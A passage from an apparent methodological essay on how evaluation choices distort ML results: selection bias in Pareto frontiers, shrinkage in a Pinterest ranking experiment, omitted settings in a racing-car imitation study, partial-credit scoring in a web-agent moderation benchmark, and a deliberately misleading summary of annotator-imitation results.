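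For Qwen on VariErr, the loss of accuracy may be easier to establish than the gain in recognisability. The pattern across settings is better evidence for the gain, since ImiScore rose in eleven of the twelve steps to a looser policy.

### Why a frontier looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher tests ten identical copies, each with a true accuracy of 60% and a true ImiScore of 0.90. The measurement errors are independent, with standard deviations of about 2.45 points for accuracy and 0.037 for ImiScore. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured accuracy will be about 63.8% and the highest measured ImiScore about 0.957. These two scores will usually belong to different copies.

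The number of copies on the frontier is also easy to work out. Rank the copies from the most accurate to the least. The copy in place $k$ is on the frontier only if its ImiScore is the highest so far, which has a chance of $1/k$. The expected number is

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10}\approx 2.9$$

The researcher would draw a frontier through about three copies and might report that giving up 3.8 points of accuracy raises ImiScore by 0.057, even though the copies don't differ at all. Using the same test items for every copy reduces the problem. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all ten copies, the false range is half as wide, but the expected number of copies on the frontier is still 2.9.

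A plot of frontier models alone will show a trade-off even if accuracy and imitation mostly rise together across all the models tested. If one frontier model is more accurate than another, it must score lower on imitation. Otherwise it would dominate the other, and the other would not be on the frontier.

The remedy for the inflated scores is to choose the frontier on one dataset and remeasure the chosen models on another. In the example above, the copies' scores would fall back to 60% and 0.90 on average. Zhou and colleagues did something like this at Pinterest, where the two goals were saves and views of items related to something the user had looked at. They estimated the effect of 25 weights from a week of logged traffic, picked three from the resulting frontier, and tested each on 1% of live traffic for two weeks.

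| Weight on related views | Saves, predicted | Saves, observed | Related views, predicted | Related views, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The three weights ranked in the predicted order on both goals, so the frontier was useful for choosing among them. But the middle weight was predicted to improve both goals and improved only saves, and the largest predicted gain in related views shrank by three quarters in practice. Selection may explain part of the shrinkage, and measurement may explain another part, because the predictions counted at most one save and one related view per request.

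Zhou and colleagues emphasise the correlations between predicted and observed changes, 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related views. But a correlation does not measure shrinkage, and each of these was calculated from three points. Three pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation of 0.986 or stronger, positive or negative, about 11% of the time.

The second experiment gives some idea of the noise. Users who frequently saved got the same weight in all three versions, so their results should have been the same, but the measured change in their saves ranged from −0.11% to +0.36%.

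### A racing frontier with the slow laps left out

Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues trained programs to drive a simulated race car quickly while staying close to the lines that professional drivers take (*Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, April 2026). They measured lap time and average sideways distance from the reference line, both of which should be low.

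They swept the imitation setting of each method, as the procedure recommends. Their own method had seven targets for closeness. One rival, which rewards closeness at every step, had five weights on that reward. Another, which rewards driving that a classifier can't tell apart from the professionals' driving, had eleven. But their frontier plot shows only non-dominated laps, and it omits any lap more than a second slower than the fastest. An appendix lists every weight for the two rivals, and nine of those sixteen settings are dominated by another setting of the same method. These are the results for the classifier-based rival:

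| Imitation weight | Lap time (s) | Distance from line (m) | Position within the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.588 | 0.141 | dominated |
| 0.9 | 68.638 | 0.152 | dominated |
| 0.7 | 68.496 | 0.137 | dominated |
| 0.5 | 67.960 | 0.134 | dominated |
| 0.3 | 67.630 | 0.128 | dominated |
| 0.1 | 66.796 | 0.124 | on the frontier |
| 0.09 | 66.698 | 0.135 | on the frontier |
| 0.07 | 66.608 | 0.139 | on the frontier |
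| 0.05 | 66.480 | 0.164 | on the frontier |
| 0.03 | 66.547 | 0.193 | dominated |
| 0.01 | 66.432 | 0.431 | on the frontier |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 made the car 1.8 seconds faster and also brought it slightly closer to the line. The trade-off starts only below 0.1, and that is the only part a frontier plot can show. Ju and colleagues write that the weight could not control the balance effectively. The full table supports that claim above 0.1, but between 0.1 and 0.05 each reduction made the lap faster and moved the car a few centimetres farther from the line.

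The choice of weight also affects the main comparison. Ju and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in that comparison, and the competing method was 0.55 seconds slower than theirs. At 0.05, it is only about 0.25 seconds slower, and it stays 0.16 metres from the line, compared with 0.29 for theirs. At that weight, neither method is better on both speed and distance from the line.

Each lap time in the main comparison is the fastest lap of a training run, averaged over twenty runs. Averaging over twenty runs is a strength that the annotator study lacks, but using the fastest lap favours erratic drivers. If two methods both average 67 seconds, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds and the other of 0.3, the best of a hundred laps will be about 66.75 for the steady one and 66.25 for the erratic one. The fastest lap is a sensible measure for qualifying, but Ju and colleagues want the program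 to stand in for a driver while engineers compare car setups, and for that purpose they themselves look at the spread over a hundred laps. The comparison should therefore report the average lap time as well as the fastest.

The appendix also shows how much a single figure can vary. The step-by-step rival with a weight of 1 takes 66.96 seconds in the main table and 66.44 in the appendix. That difference is about as large as the one between the main method and the classifier-based rival, so a report should give the number of runs beside each figure.

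### When the scoring rule picks the winner

A partial-credit rule can decide which model ranks first. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 115 moderation cases from simulated versions of Wikipedia, Reddit and an online shop's back office. The models don't imitate a particular person, and a written policy determines the right action, so the score measures outcome quality. The best action earns 1 point, an acceptable alternative earns 0.8 and any other action earns 0. For example, passing a fraudulent refund request to a human earns 0.8 if the best action was to deny it.

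Sakib and colleagues then rescored the same answers, giving credit only for the best action. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the models was 0.94 on Reddit, 0.58 in the shop and 0.33 on Wikipedia.

They attribute this to how the alternatives are arranged. On Reddit, actions come in interchangeable pairs, so partial credit raises every model's score by a similar amount. In the shop, "flag and monitor" is an acceptable alternative to three different best actions, which helps models that tend to wait. With partial credit, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Small 4 nearly tied there, at 32.4% and 34.0%. Without it, they scored 10.0% and 26.0%. These scores imply that GPT-5.1 chose the best action 5 times out of 50 and an acceptable alternative 14 times, while Mistral Small 4 chose the best action 13 times and an acceptable alternative 5 times.

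Neither rule is obviously wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of the partial-credit decisions, and handing a doubtful case to a person is often sensible. Researchers should therefore choose the rule in advance and report the results under both. Some of the change in the models' order on Wikipedia is also probably due to chance, because there were only 35 cases, which gives a standard error of about 8 points, and three of the eight models were tied to begin with.

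Copies of people raise the same problem whenever answers lie on a scale. On R2, exact matches and the average miss favoured different copies.

Sakib and colleagues also checked whether their ranking of the models' reasoning depended on which language model judged it. They ran the replacement judge twice and, for each site, reported the run that correlated better with the original judge. The better of two equally noisy results is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, so this check has the same upward bias as the frontier, on a smaller scale. Reporting both runs would have avoided this.

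### The same results, written up twice

Here is an invented summary of Qwen's results on VariErr in which every number is correct:

> Training on unrestricted pairs brings copies of annotators to within 5% of human recognisability. It beats fine-tuning on all three measures of imitation: ImiScore (0.955 against 0.859), Feature KL (0.064 against 0.084) and attribution by a language-model judge (34.3% against 30.0%). Label accuracy is more than ten points higher than with a standard prompt.

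The summary changes its baseline halfway through. It compares the imitation scores with fine-tuning, but compares accuracy with a prompt that has no information about the person, which hides a fall of more than six points from fine-tuning. "Within 5%" treats ImiScore as a percentage of likeness, but ImiScore describes how one classifier responds to groups of twenty outputs. The judge's gain of 4.3 points is not much larger than the 3 points by which its verdicts on apparently identical copies have varied. The summary also leaves out the other pair policies. Chen and colleagues, who report the fall in accuracy, didn't write anything like this summary.

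A fuller version starts with a table of every policy, with reference points above and below:

| Copy | Labels matched, out of 400 | ImiScore | Feature KL | Judge | Updates after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no personal data | 189 (47.2%) | −0.034 | 2.394 | 23.7% | none |
| always "neutral" | about 208 (52%) | | | | none |
| fine-tuning only | 255 (63.8%) | 0.859 [0.795, 0.936] | 0.084 | 30.0% | none |
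| CAPO, same label | 251 (62.7%) | 0.888 [0.823, 0.969] | 0.081 | 32.8% | 53 |
| CAPO, near label | 232 (58.0%) | 0.940 | 0.068 | 30.2% | 83 |
| CAPO, no restriction | 230 (57.5%) | 0.955 | 0.064 | 34.3% | 86 |
| the annotators' own writing | | 1 | 0 | | |

With the saved outputs, a researcher could add the missing intervals and repeat the rows for each annotator. The text beside the table might read:

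Looser training pairs probably made Qwen's copies of four annotators easier to recognise, but the copies matched fewer of the annotators' labels. Compared with same-label pairs, unrestricted pairs raised ImiScore from 0.888 to 0.955 and lowered label accuracy from 62.7% to 57.5%, a loss of 21 judgments out of 400. If the two sets of answers are independent, the accuracy loss is 1.5 standard errors and the ImiScore gain is about 1.3. A paired test would probably make the loss clearer. The judge's results show no clear change. Unrestricted training also used 62% more updates, so the looser pairs may not be the only cause. Each policy was also trained only once. With Llama, the same change raised ImiScore from 0.964 to 1.008, about the annotators' own level. Llama's label accuracy was almost unchanged (51.2% and 51.7%) and close to what a copy would get by always answering "neutral".
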